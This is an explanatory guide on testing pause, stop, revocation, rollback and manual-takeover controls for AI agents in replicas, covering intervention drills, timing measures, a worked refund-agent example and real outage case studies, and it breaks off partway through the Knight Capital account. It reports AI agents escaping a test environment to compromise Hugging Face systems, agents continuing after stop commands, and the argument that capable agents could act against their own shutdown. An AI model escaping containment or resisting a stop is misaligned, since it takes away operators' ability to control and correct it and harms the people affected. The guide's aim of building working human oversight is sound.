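# Testing human intervention in sandboxes and digital twins before a live incident

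## What is tested, where, and why before an incident

Organisations that run automated systems usually keep some way for a person to pause, stop, override or undo what the system does. Testing human intervention means trying these controls before anyone needs them in a real incident, mostly on a copy of the system. Suppose a retailer's AI agent reads complaints, looks up orders and issues refunds through a payment provider. The operations team has had a stop button since the agent went into service, but nobody has pressed it. If the agent starts refunding goods that customers never sent back, someone will press the button for the first time while the retailer is losing money, without knowing whether it halts the refunds already in the queue.

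The refund agent in daily use is a live system because its actions have real effects. People run tests on a replica, which is any stand-in for the live system. Staff control the system through its administrative tools, which are the consoles, accounts, commands and scripts, including the stop button. An intervention is a human action that pauses, stops, restricts, overrides or reverses what the system is doing. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* explains that the agent consists of an AI model and a harness. The harness is ordinary software that connects the model to files, accounts and tools, and so determines which actions the agent can take. Telling the model to stop achieves little if the harness still lets it use the payment system.

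One reason to test early is that a late stop achieves little. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machinery, lists six places where someone can halt a running agent, from the model down to the electricity supply. Halting the agent at any of them does not reverse payments or recall messages that have already gone out.

Operators also can't learn much about their own stop controls from other people's accidents. Perez had two language models code some 1,400 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms, and in roughly 80% of the 1,213 retained cases nothing stopped the system. These cases include deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scoring, so the figure is not a failure rate for stop controls, but it does mean there are few real stops to learn from.

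Testing a shutdown on the live system is possible but expensive. In *What even is an AI kill switch?* (2026), Hall interviews Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, who points out that a shutdown carries competitive and operational costs, which give companies a reason not to use a switch even where one is easy to build. Testing on a replica avoids most of these costs.

### Five interventions and what each leaves behind

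*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines interruptibility as human operators' ability to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions safely at any point, through mechanisms that the agent cannot tamper with. These four interventions differ most in what they leave behind.

Pausing the refund agent stops it mid-task and keeps its memory and queue intact. Staff can easily lift a pause, so it is the natural response to a doubtful alarm. But a pause also preserves the faulty plan, and complaints accumulate while the agent is stopped. When the agent resumes, it may work through the backlog at full speed.

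Stopping an agent ends its process, but work it has handed on to something else may continue. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a separate task that runs if the agent's regular signal ceases. Stopping the agent triggers this task, so staff have to disable the task first. Factory engineers face a version of this problem, and Perez notes that their machinery standards distinguish a stop that cuts the power immediately from one that brings the machine to rest under control before cutting the power. Some agent software offers neither kind of stop. *Airlock* (2026) compares the controls in common toolkits for building agents and finds no stop or cancel command in one of them, CrewAI, only limits on running time and the number of iterations.

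Revoking credentials removes the agent's passwords and digital keys but leaves the agent running. It can no longer issue refunds through that account, but it may keep trying or achieve the same result with another tool. Revocation also takes effect only when other systems recheck the agent's permissions. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by cyber-security agencies from five countries, describes a customer-support agent that relies on cached authorisations, which are permissions the system checked once and stored. An attacker who has taken over one component uses them to reach the agents that handle billing and refunds. A payment service that also cached permissions could keep accepting the refund agent's key for some time after staff had revoked it.

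*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines rollback as returning to an earlier checkpoint and taking a compensating action for every effect that has already taken hold, provided that such an action is available. One is often available for a changed database entry. Reversing a refund means charging the customer again, and the customer may object or the card may have expired. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance also uses "rollback" for returning to a known-good version of the agent, which repairs the software but doesn't recover any money.

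In a manual takeover, or manual fallback, staff do the agent's work themselves, reading complaints and issuing refunds with conventional tools. The workload is as large as before, and after a year of automation few employees may remember the refund rules or still have an account with the payment provider. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, argues that organisations need a plan for the disruption that a shutdown causes. A takeover does not stop the agent, and if staff and the agent both keep issuing refunds, some customers will be paid twice.

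In a real incident, staff would probably combine several of these, such as a pause, then revocation, then a stop once they know what is in the queue. Testing only the button covers one part of that sequence.

### Replicas, and what they leave out

*AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) compares test environments by the evidence each can yield. The main kinds compare as follows with the staging copy that most software teams already have.

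| Replica | What it represents | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Staging copy | A second installation of the organisation's own software, with the same administrative tools and with test data | Real customers and money, full traffic, and often the live behaviour of other firms' services |
| Sandbox | The system at work inside limits on what it can reach, with a record of what it does | Whatever lies beyond the limits, including the effects of the actions that they block |
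| Simulator | A modelled world that responds to the system's actions, such as a road or a stream of invented customers | Anything that the modellers omitted or got wrong |
| Cyber range | A closed-off network in which people practise attack and defence | Physical consequences, unless the range connects to equipment or to a model of it |
| Digital twin | One particular physical asset, such as a turbine, in a model that data from the asset keep up to date | Conditions that no sensor measures, and changes to the asset that have not reached the model |
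| Hardware-in-the-loop rig | The real controller, with its real timing, wired to a simulated plant | The surroundings in the field, including wear, weather and people |

The kinds overlap. Singh and colleagues describe a warehouse robot whose actual controller and gripper run on a rig while a model simulates the warehouse around them. A safety relay trips if the contact exceeds the permitted limits, so the experiment includes an intervention as well as a machine. It does not test the risk of a person walking into the gripper's path, because no one does so during the experiment.

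The refund agent needs a simpler test setup. A staging copy in a sandbox, with a dummy payment service, would show whether the button empties the queue, but not how long the real payment provider takes to act on a cancellation. Fidelity is how closely a replica matches the live system in the respects that a given claim depends on, so the same replica can have high fidelity for one claim and almost none for another.

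A regulatory sandbox is a legal arrangement, not a replica. An authority lets a firm try out a product within limits and under supervision, and the firm may be serving real customers as it does so. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority developed one for finance, and the European Union's AI Act provides for others. These schemes produce approvals, reports and guidance, which Singh and colleagues do not treat as technical validation.

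### The intervention chain

There are seven steps between the first wrong refund and repaired accounts: detect, decide, authorise, execute, propagate, confirm and recover. A clerk notices refunds for goods that never came back. Someone decides that this is a fault rather than the usual January returns. Someone with the authority to halt the agent approves the halt, someone issues the command, and it travels to every queue and service working on the agent's behalf. Staff then check that the refunds have stopped and correct what they can.

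Each step depends on the one before, so the chain works only if every step does. If each of the seven steps works 95% of the time, independently of the others, the chain works 0.95⁷ of the time, or about 70%. Real steps are not independent. If one outage both hides the refunds from the clerk and locks the engineer out of the console, two failures fall in the same incident, so the chain works somewhat more often than 70% of the time, though never more than 95%. Shared causes also make backups less useful, because a second console doesn't help if the same outage takes down both.

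Recorded cases show intervention failing at different steps. Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga says in Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents* that the hard part of detection is knowing in time which agent to stop. It can be just as unclear who has the authority to stop it. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* raises the question of whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer shuts down an agent that is part of software the customer has bought.

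Perez describes an accident at a station near Boston in February 2026, in which a man was caught at the foot of an escalator. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them, which worked, and he later died. The transit authority then ran a campaign to remind riders of the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second person that July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. The shared escalator makes the two incidents easier to compare, but they are too few to show that the campaign caused the faster response.

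*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes how an alignment director at Meta tried to stop her agent from deleting her inbox, but the commands she sent from her phone had no effect. She had to get to her computer to end the process, and by then more than 200 emails had been permanently deleted. The paper also describes an Australian telecommunications firm whose incident bot kept sending out technicians by mistake while staff were trying to stop it. Halting the bot did not recall technicians who were already on the road.

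Confirmation is easy to skip because the screen looks the same whether the whole problem has stopped or only the agent has. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* warns that a quiet dashboard can make the trouble seem over while connected services are still working through earlier instructions. Residual activity is anything that continues after a stop command has reported success.

The speed of the button can matter much less than the speed of earlier steps in the chain. Time to stop is the time from the first harmful action to the last. Suppose a runaway agent issues thirty wrong refunds a minute, and staff take twenty minutes to notice, ten to decide, eight to reach someone who can authorise a halt and one to press the button. The command then takes another minute to reach every queue. In those forty minutes, the agent issues 1,200 refunds. Noticing twice as fast would prevent 300 of them, while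 a button that works twice as fast would prevent fifteen.

### Functional tests, drills and red-teaming

A functional test checks whether a control does what its makers intended when operated correctly. For example, an engineer presses the stop button in the staging copy and watches the queue. A drill is a planned, timed rehearsal that checks whether the people on duty can carry out the whole chain in the time they have, against pass criteria written beforehand. Red-teamers look for ways the arrangement could fail, whether through an opponent's actions or bad luck.

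The answers can differ. The refund button might halt the queue within two seconds, but a drill could still fail because nobody on the night shift has an account for the console. After the night shift gets accounts, a red team might notice that staff sign in to the console through the same service whose failure would cause the emergency.

Grance, Nolan and colleagues (2006), in *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities*, draw a similar distinction between training personnel, exercising plans and testing systems. Current usage is looser. For example, Homeland Security Newswire recommends a "stand-down drill" to check that a team of agents that has been ordered to stop can no longer reach any system and has stopped all activity. This is useful to know, but the drill is in effect a functional test, since it is not timed and does not involve the night shift.

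### Where the practice comes from

Rehearsed intervention is much older than AI agents. Nuclear operators trained on simulated control rooms before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and American regulators later came to require simulators that reproduce a specific plant's control room. Computing departments prepared for fires and floods in a similar way, by restoring backups elsewhere and checking what was missing. By 2006 the practice was established enough for the US standards institute NIST to publish the guide by Grance and colleagues. Large web companies went further and caused faults deliberately. In 2011 Netflix engineers described Chaos Monkey, a program that switched off servers at random during working hours, when staff were available to deal with the result.

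These traditions mostly assume that the equipment won't resist being stopped. Perez argues that AI agents are different because a sufficiently capable one can act against its own stop. This problem became more widely known in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. IT Brew reports that two days after OpenAI disclosed this, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the ability to halt them. On 20 August the UK's National Cyber Security Centre issued interim advice on the same problem. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the advice is that organisations should be able to halt autonomous activity immediately, if necessary by restricting an agent's network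 access and its link to the model.

OpenAI meanwhile changed how its staff decide whether to pause an activity. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a procedure in which an automated monitor alerts staff to dangerous behaviour, and they must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. The company says that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This claim, made with hindsight, concerns detection and doesn't establish how quickly the team would have acted on the page.

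## How to design and run an intervention drill

A drill can show an organisation in advance how quickly its staff respond to an alert. There is still little guidance on running drills for AI. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, argues that existing incident-response models do not fit the most advanced AI. It proposes playbooks, which are written procedures for decisions such as when to revoke access or roll back a model version, and recommends validating them through exercises before organisations adopt them widely. For now, anyone designing a drill has to borrow methods from computing departments and web companies.

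### Choosing a format

The cheapest format is a tabletop exercise, which Grance and colleagues describe as a two-to-eight-hour meeting where people with roles in an emergency plan talk through a scenario without using any equipment. A facilitator asks questions and a data collector takes notes. For the refund agent, the facilitator might say that it is two in the morning and refunds have tripled, then ask who approves a halt. If two managers each name the other, the exercise has already found a problem worth fixing. It can't show how long anything takes, because participants say "I'd revoke the key" instead of revoking it. Grance and colleagues also warn against long scenarios, which participants tend to pick apart instead of responding to them.

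In a functional exercise, staff carry out their duties in a simulated working environment at close to real speed. Unlike a functional test, it checks people and procedures. Controllers sit in a separate room with a timed list of events and the expected response to each, and they release scripted messages called injects. One inject in the guide reports that the vehicle carrying the backup tapes is stuck in traffic and will arrive three hours late. Other staff play outside parties; for example, one could answer the phone as the payment provider's help desk and put the caller on hold.

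Grance and colleagues use the word "test" only for equipment. A test uses measurable results to establish whether a component, a system or everything that supports a plan works in conditions as close to daily operation as possible. The most extensive tests can also include a scenario and injects, in which case they differ from a functional exercise mainly in using operational systems where possible. Using operational systems can disrupt the business, so organisations sometimes use systems that mimic them. A drill on a staging copy of the refund agent is therefore both a functional exercise for the night shift and a test of the stop tools.

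Web companies hold "game days", on which organisers cause failures and teams respond. *Game Days* (2014), a set of university course notes, gives the example of a failed switch that cuts off part of a data centre. Recovery requires moving both the service that looks up network addresses and the staff directory to their backups. Engineers can test each move separately and often, but the game day shows whether both moves work together.

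Google's reliability engineers founded its Disaster Recovery Testing programme, or DiRT, in 2006, according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*. *Weathering the Unexpected* (Krishnan, 2012), the company's own account, describes an annual exercise lasting several days in which staff break live systems and prevent key experts and managers from helping. One year the organisers simulated an earthquake by taking down a data centre near the headquarters in Mountain View, California. Some teams tried to move their services to their own workstations, but the organisers had disconnected the headquarters as well. Losing the data centre also disrupted the login systems, which locked most teams out of their workstations. Unable to work, the engineers all went to dinner at the same time and overwhelmed the cafeterias. Testing one service at a time would have been very unlikely to reveal this combination of problems.

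| Format | What staff do | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | Talk through a scenario | Unclear authority, missing contacts, contradictions in the plan | How long anything takes, and whether the tools work |
| Functional exercise | Respond to injects in a simulated environment | Slow or missing steps, expired accounts, poor handovers | How the live equipment behaves |
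| Test | Operate a component, a system or everything behind a plan | Whether the equipment meets a measurable standard | In a narrow test, whether staff would notice a fault and get approval to act |
| Game day or DiRT | Respond to failures that organisers cause, often in several systems at once | Dependencies between systems and between teams | Whether a replica would have shown the same at less risk, since drills on production systems can cause real outages |

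Krishnan recommends starting small. The first DiRT tests covered only Google's main user-facing services, had to be harmless, and were based on a hypothetical disaster. Some were not very useful, but they got teams to take part. A retailer could likewise begin with an afternoon's tabletop exercise and move to the staging copy once the managers agree on who approves a halt.

### Writing a claim that can fail

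Preparation starts with a list of everything the agent can do and the tools that can stop each action. The refund agent issues refunds, writes to customers, edits order records and schedules follow-up tasks. The stop button may halt the refunds and messages but leave the scheduler running. *Safe AI Evaluation* recommends continuously recording the work each agent starts or passes on, and the permissions involved, in a log the agent can't alter. If that log has gaps, staff may have to interrupt unrelated tasks to be sure of halting the right ones.

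An action with no tool beside it is already a finding, so no drill is needed to confirm it. Google treats known weaknesses similarly. Krishnan explains that engineers who know their service would not survive a test can skip it and accept a failure, but no service can skip a test and be counted as having passed.

Next, the organisers write a claim that the drill could disprove, such as "An on-call operator can halt all refunds within ten minutes." "Staff remain in control of the agent" is too vague to test. For the drill to test the refund claim, the organisers must first define its terms. The on-call operator is whoever is on the rota that night, even if the engineer who built the button would be faster. "All refunds" includes those in the queue. The ten minutes run from the first wrong refund, because starting the clock at the alert would leave out the time it took to notice the problem.

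The time limit for intervening should depend on how much the organisation can afford to lose. An agent that issues 12 wrong refunds a minute, averaging £40 each, costs £480 a minute, so a retailer prepared to lose £5,000 has a little over ten minutes to stop it.

Organisers should write down the pass criteria beforehand. Otherwise, they may round an eleven-minute stop down to "about ten" in the report. Grance and colleagues ask for expected results that are objective, measurable and as repeatable as is reasonable. The refund drill might require that the last wrong refund comes within ten minutes, that the payment ledger then shows no new refunds for a set period, that staff produce a complete list of wrong refunds by the end of the shift, and that no genuine request is lost. Without that last criterion, staff could pass by wiping the whole queue.

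A drill also needs abort conditions, under which the organisers end it themselves. For tests of AI agents, *Safe AI Evaluation* recommends stopping any activity that could affect real systems or people, that exceeds the agreed limits or that observers can no longer monitor adequately. A single request from the staging copy to the real payment provider would be enough to end the drill. Grance and colleagues want every member of the test team to be able to end a test immediately. The abort should not depend on the stop button, because the drill is testing whether that button is reliable. Organisers could instead cut the staging copy's network connection.

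Google's *Emergency Response* shows why teams also need to rehearse aborting a drill. Engineers blocked access to one database out of a hundred, hoping to find hidden dependencies. Within minutes, people inside and outside the company could not reach key systems. The engineers aborted the test immediately but could not reverse the change, because they had never tried the reversal in a test environment. They restored access within an hour using another method, which they had tested. Google now requires engineers to test the reversal thoroughly before any test on that scale.

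### Preparing the replica and starting the fault

The replica needs the same console, accounts and number of workers as the live system. Workers are copies of the agent that run side by side and share the queue. The replica also needs a dummy payment provider that keeps its own ledger. Krishnan warns that a sandbox's configuration can differ significantly from production, which makes the outcome less realistic.

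It is easy to choose the wrong alert settings for a drill. *Safe AI Evaluation* notes that evaluators may flag more doubtful events during a high-risk test than they could in daily operation, where false alarms would cause too many interruptions. If a drill uses the more sensitive test settings, staff will seem to notice faults faster than they would in daily operation. The organisers should also try the stop button once beforehand to check that it works, but leave a thorough search for faults in the tools to a red team.

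The participants should be the people who would be on duty. Anyone who helped design the test knows too much to take part, but Grance and colleagues suggest using such people as observers or controllers. It also helps to practise with many people, as Cloudflare did after two global outages in late 2025. The company carries internet traffic for other firms, and its staff reach internal systems through its own security products, so a network-wide outage could cut them off from the tools they need for repairs. Only a handful of people had emergency ("break-glass") access, and only to a few tools. Cloudflare built backup authorisation for 18 key services, held exercises in small teams and then, on 7 April 2026, ran a drill across the engineering department with more than 200 participants. Its account gives no timings, so it doesn't show how fast engineers can use the emergency route.

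To start the fault, an organiser might change one rule in the staging copy so that the agent no longer checks whether the goods came back. If staff know when the drill will happen, they will be watching the dashboard, so the time they take to notice means little, though the later steps are still worth timing. An unannounced drill also tests whether staff detect the fault and answer the pager. By 2012 Google was bringing down several data-centre clusters and offices without notice, and Krishnan reports that teams resolved most of the scenarios painlessly.

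Surprise is harder to arrange in a replica because nobody watches a staging copy at night. Organisers can send its alerts to the real pager, but the responder will probably recognise the staging address when they open the console. It is easier to decide to halt a test agent than one that serves customers, so the drill will tend to understate how long people hesitate. A few insiders, including the duty manager, have to know about the drill so that nobody rings the real payment provider or sends customers a warning. It seems sensible to announce drills until the chain works, and then to tell staff only that one will happen in the next few weeks.

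Some runs should contain no fault, only unusual but harmless activity such as the rush of returns in January. Otherwise a team that halts the agent at every alert will appear to perform very well.

### Timing, confirming and restoring

Organisers record when each step ends. The ledger shows the first and last wrong refunds, the pager shows when somebody responded, and the console log shows when the command went out. Deciding and authorising leave fewer traces, so a data collector has to sit with the team and note when someone concludes there is a fault and when someone with authority agrees to a halt. The clocks have to match, because if the console runs three minutes slow, a three-minute wait for approval can be missing from the record.

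Authorisation deserves close attention, judging by Google's exercises. In the earthquake exercise, the approval-tracking system moved to its backup successfully, but the only people who could approve anything or change the list of approvers were at the disconnected headquarters. In another exercise, a data centre on generator power had to buy a great deal of diesel without those approvers. Staff didn't know where to find Google's emergency spending procedure, and they found an employee who was willing to put the six-digit sum on his own credit card.

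Observers should also note which intervention the team chose, because scoring only speed can reward a harmful one. Google's *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* describes a YouTube outage in which engineers tried a risky way of shedding load and set off a cascading failure. An operator who revokes the retailer's entire access to the payment provider would stop the refunds in seconds, but would also stop every sale.

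Staff then confirm the stop with evidence from outside the system. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, call an agent's success verifiable only if it can be checked against evidence other than the model's own account. They also say that having a takeover button does not prove that control is effective. A console's report on its own command is not independent evidence either. In the refund drill, the outside evidence is the dummy provider's ledger, which neither the agent nor the console can edit. *Safe AI Evaluation* adds that this check should follow an urgent stop and never delay it. Agents that hand work to other agents need a more thorough check, such as a stand-down drill.

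Before restarting the agent, staff check its configuration, saved instructions and queued tasks for anything that could start the fault again. They can practise the software rollback separately. Google Cloud suggests doing this while a new release is running well. Engineers go back to the old version and, if that works, review the logs and return to the new release. If the rollback fails, they can still return to the new release and investigate the failure.

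Participants and observers debrief straight after the drill, and the organisers write a report listing the required corrections. Serious lapses should go to management the same day. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), which recommends regular tabletop simulations for AI companies and government agencies, favours reviews without blame because they encourage the people closest to an incident to be honest about it. The same applies to drills, since an operator who expects a reprimand for noticing a problem late will be tempted to understate the delay.

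The team then fixes what failed and repeats the drill, which often exposes another fault. Google had a written plan for emergency communications, but in the first DiRT exercise only one person found it and joined the right conference call. In the next drill more than 100 people found it, and the organisers discovered that the line held only 40 callers. On another call, someone put the line on hold and everyone else heard the hold music, which showed Google that it needed a way to remove callers.

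Grance and colleagues advise repeating exercises periodically and after changes to the organisation or the plan, and testing more often where staff turnover is high. For an AI agent, a new model or tool is a good reason to repeat the drill. The number of passes needed to trust the result is a statistical question.

### The measures

Time to stop runs until the last harmful action, even if the console showed success earlier. Organisers should record the time of that success message separately, because residual activity is counted from then. They can express residual activity as a duration, a number of actions or a sum of money. It helps to give all three, since one large payment may matter more than an hour of small ones.

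Recovery time starts at the last harmful action and ends when the service works normally and staff have corrected what they can. The end point needs a precise definition because the same incident can give very different recovery times. *Emergency Response* describes a fault in Google's automation that sent every machine in its small server installations worldwide to have its disks wiped. Engineers switched off the automation to prevent further damage, and within an hour they had diverted all traffic elsewhere, which officially ended the outage. They rebuilt the first installation within three hours of the start, restored most of the capacity within three days, and expected the rest to take another month or two.

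The missed-alarm rate is the share of runs with a fault in which nobody notices it within the time allowed. The false-alarm rate is the share of fault-free runs in which an alarm goes off. It helps to count separately the false alarms that lead to a halt, because dismissing an alarm takes only a few minutes, while halting a healthy agent interrupts the service.

Even a low false-alarm rate can be a nuisance when real faults are rare. If a monitor raises a false alarm in 1% of fault-free hours and the agent has two real faults a year, staff will see about 88 false alarms a year and at most two true ones. They will learn to doubt the monitor, which will slow the decision step. True alarms can also get in the way. During another Google outage, constant alerts overwhelmed the engineers on call and cluttered the emergency channels. A drill should therefore count the alerts each responder receives.

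### A worked example

Suppose the drill runs with 20 workers that issue wrong refunds at the same rate, together making 12 a minute at an average of £40 each. Staff take six minutes to notice, four to decide and three to get approval. The command then takes two minutes to reach the workers, and for simplicity they all keep working at full speed until then. One worker misses the command and runs for another hour.

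| Step | Minutes | Time on the clock | Wrong refunds | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | 6 | 6 | 72 | £2,880 |
| Decide | 4 | 10 | 48 | £1,920 |
| Authorise | 3 | 13 | 36 | £1,440 |
| Execute and propagate | 2 | 15 | 24 | £960 |
| Subtotal at the reported stop | 15 | 15 | 180 | £7,200 |
| One worker still running | 60 | 75 | 36 | £1,440 |
| Total | 75 | 75 | 216 | £8,640 |

The claim that an operator could halt all refunds within ten minutes fails because stopping them takes 75 minutes, although the console would show 15.

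Each minute saved before the reported stop is worth £480, whichever step it comes from, so the retailer should look for the minutes that are easiest to remove. Detection offers the largest possible saving. An alert for refunds without a matching return might halve detection time, saving three minutes and £1,440. Removing the authorisation step, so that the on-call operator can pause the agent alone, would save the same amount and needs only a change of policy. The operator would probably pause a healthy agent now and then, but a pause is easy to lift. Even instant propagation would save only £960. With the new alert and the new policy, 19 of the workers would stop after nine minutes, which is within the limit.

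Neither change affects the twentieth worker, which costs as much in its extra hour as the whole group does in three minutes. Catching it within an hour is also fairly lucky. If nobody had compared the ledger with the console until the next morning, eight hours later, that worker would have issued 288 more refunds worth £11,520, more than all 20 cost before the reported stop.

A status light that turns green when the console sends the command would have made this delay likely, because it doesn't show whether the workers carried it out. The refund graph would not help much either. The rate drops by 95%, from 12 a minute to 0.6, and the line then looks flat on a scale that fits the incident. The remaining sign is a new entry in the provider's ledger about every 100 seconds.

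A quick look at the ledger could miss the remaining refunds. If they arrive at random, the chance of seeing none in a given number of minutes is e^(−0.6 × minutes), which is 55% for one minute, 5% for five, and about one in 400 for ten. The pass criterion should therefore require that no refunds appear for at least ten minutes after the reported stop, and for much longer if a single worker might act only once an hour. The console could also ask every worker to acknowledge the command. If only nineteen of twenty workers replied, the missing reply would reveal the problem within seconds, provided that the missing worker is on the list.

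## Red-teaming the administrative tools

In the refund drill, the stop command worked on 19 workers and never reached the twentieth. A red team examining the administrative tools looks for faults like this one in the stop mechanism. Several large companies have had outages in which a control failed or made things worse. The published accounts are detailed enough to suggest tests that engineers could have run in a replica, though those tests were less obvious before the outages than they are now.

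### A path that nobody has run before

Cloudflare's staff had used their kill switch several times before 5 December 2025, when it caused an outage. The switch lets them quickly disable a problematic rule, one of many the company uses to check traffic on its way to other firms' websites. Each rule has a filter, which selects requests, and an action, such as blocking or logging them. The action "execute" runs another set of rules, and Cloudflare used an "execute" rule to test new rules before releasing them.

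According to Cloudflare's (2025) report on the outage, engineers that morning were increasing how much of each request the system could hold in memory for checking, from 128 kilobytes to one megabyte. They wanted to protect customers against a newly disclosed weakness in React, a popular framework for building websites. Their internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size and wasn't needed at the time, so they turned it off by applying the kill switch to the "execute" rule that ran it. They followed the written procedure, but nobody had ever used the switch on that type of rule.

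The proxy, the software that handles each request, correctly skipped the rule, so the test rules didn't run and the proxy never created the record that would have pointed to their results. A later piece of code collected the results of all the rules. When it reached the "execute" rule, it tried to read the record without first checking that it existed. The lookup failed, and the visitor got an error message instead of the website. This mistake had been in the code for many years.

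The change reached the whole network in about a minute. It affected customers who used both Cloudflare's older proxy and its managed set of rules, and who accounted for about 28% of the company's web (HTTP) traffic. The outage lasted about 25 minutes, until engineers reversed the change. The newer proxy kept working because its code, written in a stricter programming language, did not contain the error.

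To find such a bug in a replica, a red team would try the switch on every type of rule it can act on. Cloudflare's report names four actions, so testing each on two proxies takes eight runs. The replica also needs the managed rules and a stream of requests, because a tester who checked only that the rule was off would have missed the bug. For the refund agent, the team might press the stop button while one worker is idle, another is halfway through a refund and a third is waiting for a manager's approval. They would then check that the rest of the shop still works.

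Kill switches can still be worth having. A blogger who strongly favours them points out in Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) that every feature meant to improve reliability also adds complexity, which can create new ways to fail.

### Tools that depend on what has failed

On 4 October 2021, an engineer at Facebook (now Meta) issued a command to assess the spare capacity of its backbone, the private network that links its data centres. The command instead disconnected the entire backbone. An audit tool should have blocked the command but had a bug.

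A protective feature then made the problem worse. Facebook's DNS servers translate web addresses into the numerical addresses that computers use. When one of these servers can't reach the data centres, it withdraws the announcement that other networks use to find it. This is sensible when a single site has a fault, but with the backbone down, the servers at every site withdrew their announcements at once, and the rest of the internet could no longer find Facebook.

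Facebook (2021) reported that engineers lost both their normal access to the data centres and their out-of-band access, the separate emergency route. Many internal tools for investigating outages also stopped working because they needed DNS. The company had to send people to the data centres, where strict security slowed their access to both the buildings and the equipment. The outage lasted about six hours, according to *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously*, a conference talk by a Meta engineer (Richard, 2022).

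Facebook had practised some of this in its "storm" drills, in which staff take a service, a data centre or a whole region offline. That experience helped them to bring services back gradually. Electricity use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return could have damaged equipment or caused new crashes. The restart went fairly quickly, although one outage can't prove that the drills made the difference. But Facebook had never simulated the loss of the backbone, so staff hadn't rehearsed getting access without it, and that took hours.

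The telecommunications company Rogers had a similar failure on 8 July 2022, when more than 12 million customers lost service. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an independent review for the Canadian regulator, traces it to staff who deleted a filter while tidying router settings. Without the filter, a flood of routing information crashed the core routers within minutes. The management network, which engineers use to reach and repair equipment, ran over the same core, as did the staff's mobile phones. Rogers had to send staff SIM cards from rival operators before they could communicate properly.

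Engineers needed about 14 hours to find the cause, partly because they could not at first get the error logs from the failed routers. They had also made several changes that night and did not know which one to undo.

Rogers initially rated the upgrade as high risk. After the first five of its seven phases went well, a risk-scoring algorithm lowered the rating to "low", which allowed staff to skip laboratory tests and senior approval for the phase that failed. Cloudflare's earlier successes with its kill switch were misleading in much the same way. In both cases, people had evidence about similar actions but none about the one they were about to take.

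A red team can map everything the stop command depends on, such as the network, DNS, the login service and the phone that receives the security code. They then switch off each item in the replica and try to issue the command. If engineers take down the staging network but can still reach the staging console over the working office network, the command will succeed in the test when it would fail in a real incident. They have to block that route too, and participants should put away their company phones.

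A separate emergency route needs the same test, since Facebook had one and it failed. In a TechTarget interview about that outage, network engineer Terry Slattery recommended out-of-band access that does not rely on DNS and that engineers can operate mostly by hand. Rogers has since built a physically separate management network, bought backup connections from other providers and given its incident staff phones that work on other networks.

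### Slow or uneven propagation

Even when staff can reach the console, their command may spread more slowly than the fault. On 29 May 2025 Google added a check to Service Control, the software that decides whether to accept each request to its cloud services, along with a "red button" for turning the check off. According to Google's full incident report, which a customer reproduced in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), engineers released the code region by region, but the faulty part never ran during the release because it needed a particular kind of policy entry to trigger it.

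On 12 June an automated update added a policy with blank fields. It reached every region within seconds, and Service Control began to crash and restart worldwide. Engineers found the cause within ten minutes. They had the red button ready about 25 minutes after the incident began and finished rolling it out by about 40 minutes.

Recovery was also uneven. Smaller regions came back first, but in the large us-central1 region so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the database they all read from. Engineers limited restarts and sent some traffic to other databases. Full recovery in that region took up to two hours and 40 minutes. Google (2025) put the whole incident at three hours in its preliminary account.

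Service Control lacked randomised exponential backoff, a standard defence. With backoff, a program whose request fails waits a random time before trying again, and the range of possible waits roughly doubles after each failure. Suppose 1,000 copies of a program restart and the database can answer 100 requests a second. If every copy sends one request a second, the database receives ten times what it can handle. If the copies spread their requests over 20 seconds, it receives 50 a second, half its capacity.

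A small staging copy would probably have missed this problem, because a few copies of a program can't overload a database. Engineers could build the replica at full size, or they could shrink the database in proportion, so that 100 copies compete for ten answers a second. Not everything scales in proportion, but shrinking the database at least puts it under comparable pressure. The red team would then restart everything at once with a backlog waiting. They would also time the stop separately for every region or worker and judge it by the slowest, because an average wouldn't show that one was still running.

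Backlogs can also block the tools themselves. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) describes an earlier outage in which a rush of login attempts overwhelmed the customer dashboard for about 50 minutes, after engineers had restored most traffic. Customers who wanted to change their settings had to wait.

### A rollback that makes matters worse

Knight Capital was an American broker whose order router divided customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges. Its chaotic trading on 1 August 2012 began with a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight was installing new code that reused a flag from an old function called Power Peg. The firm had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had left it on the servers. In 2005 engineers moved the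 counter that tracked when an order was complete and never retested the function. If Power Peg ran again, it would keep sending orders even after the customer's order had been filled.

A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers and missed the last one. Knight did not require a second person to check the work. When trading opened, flagged orders reached the eighth server and started Power Peg, which sent new orders continuously.

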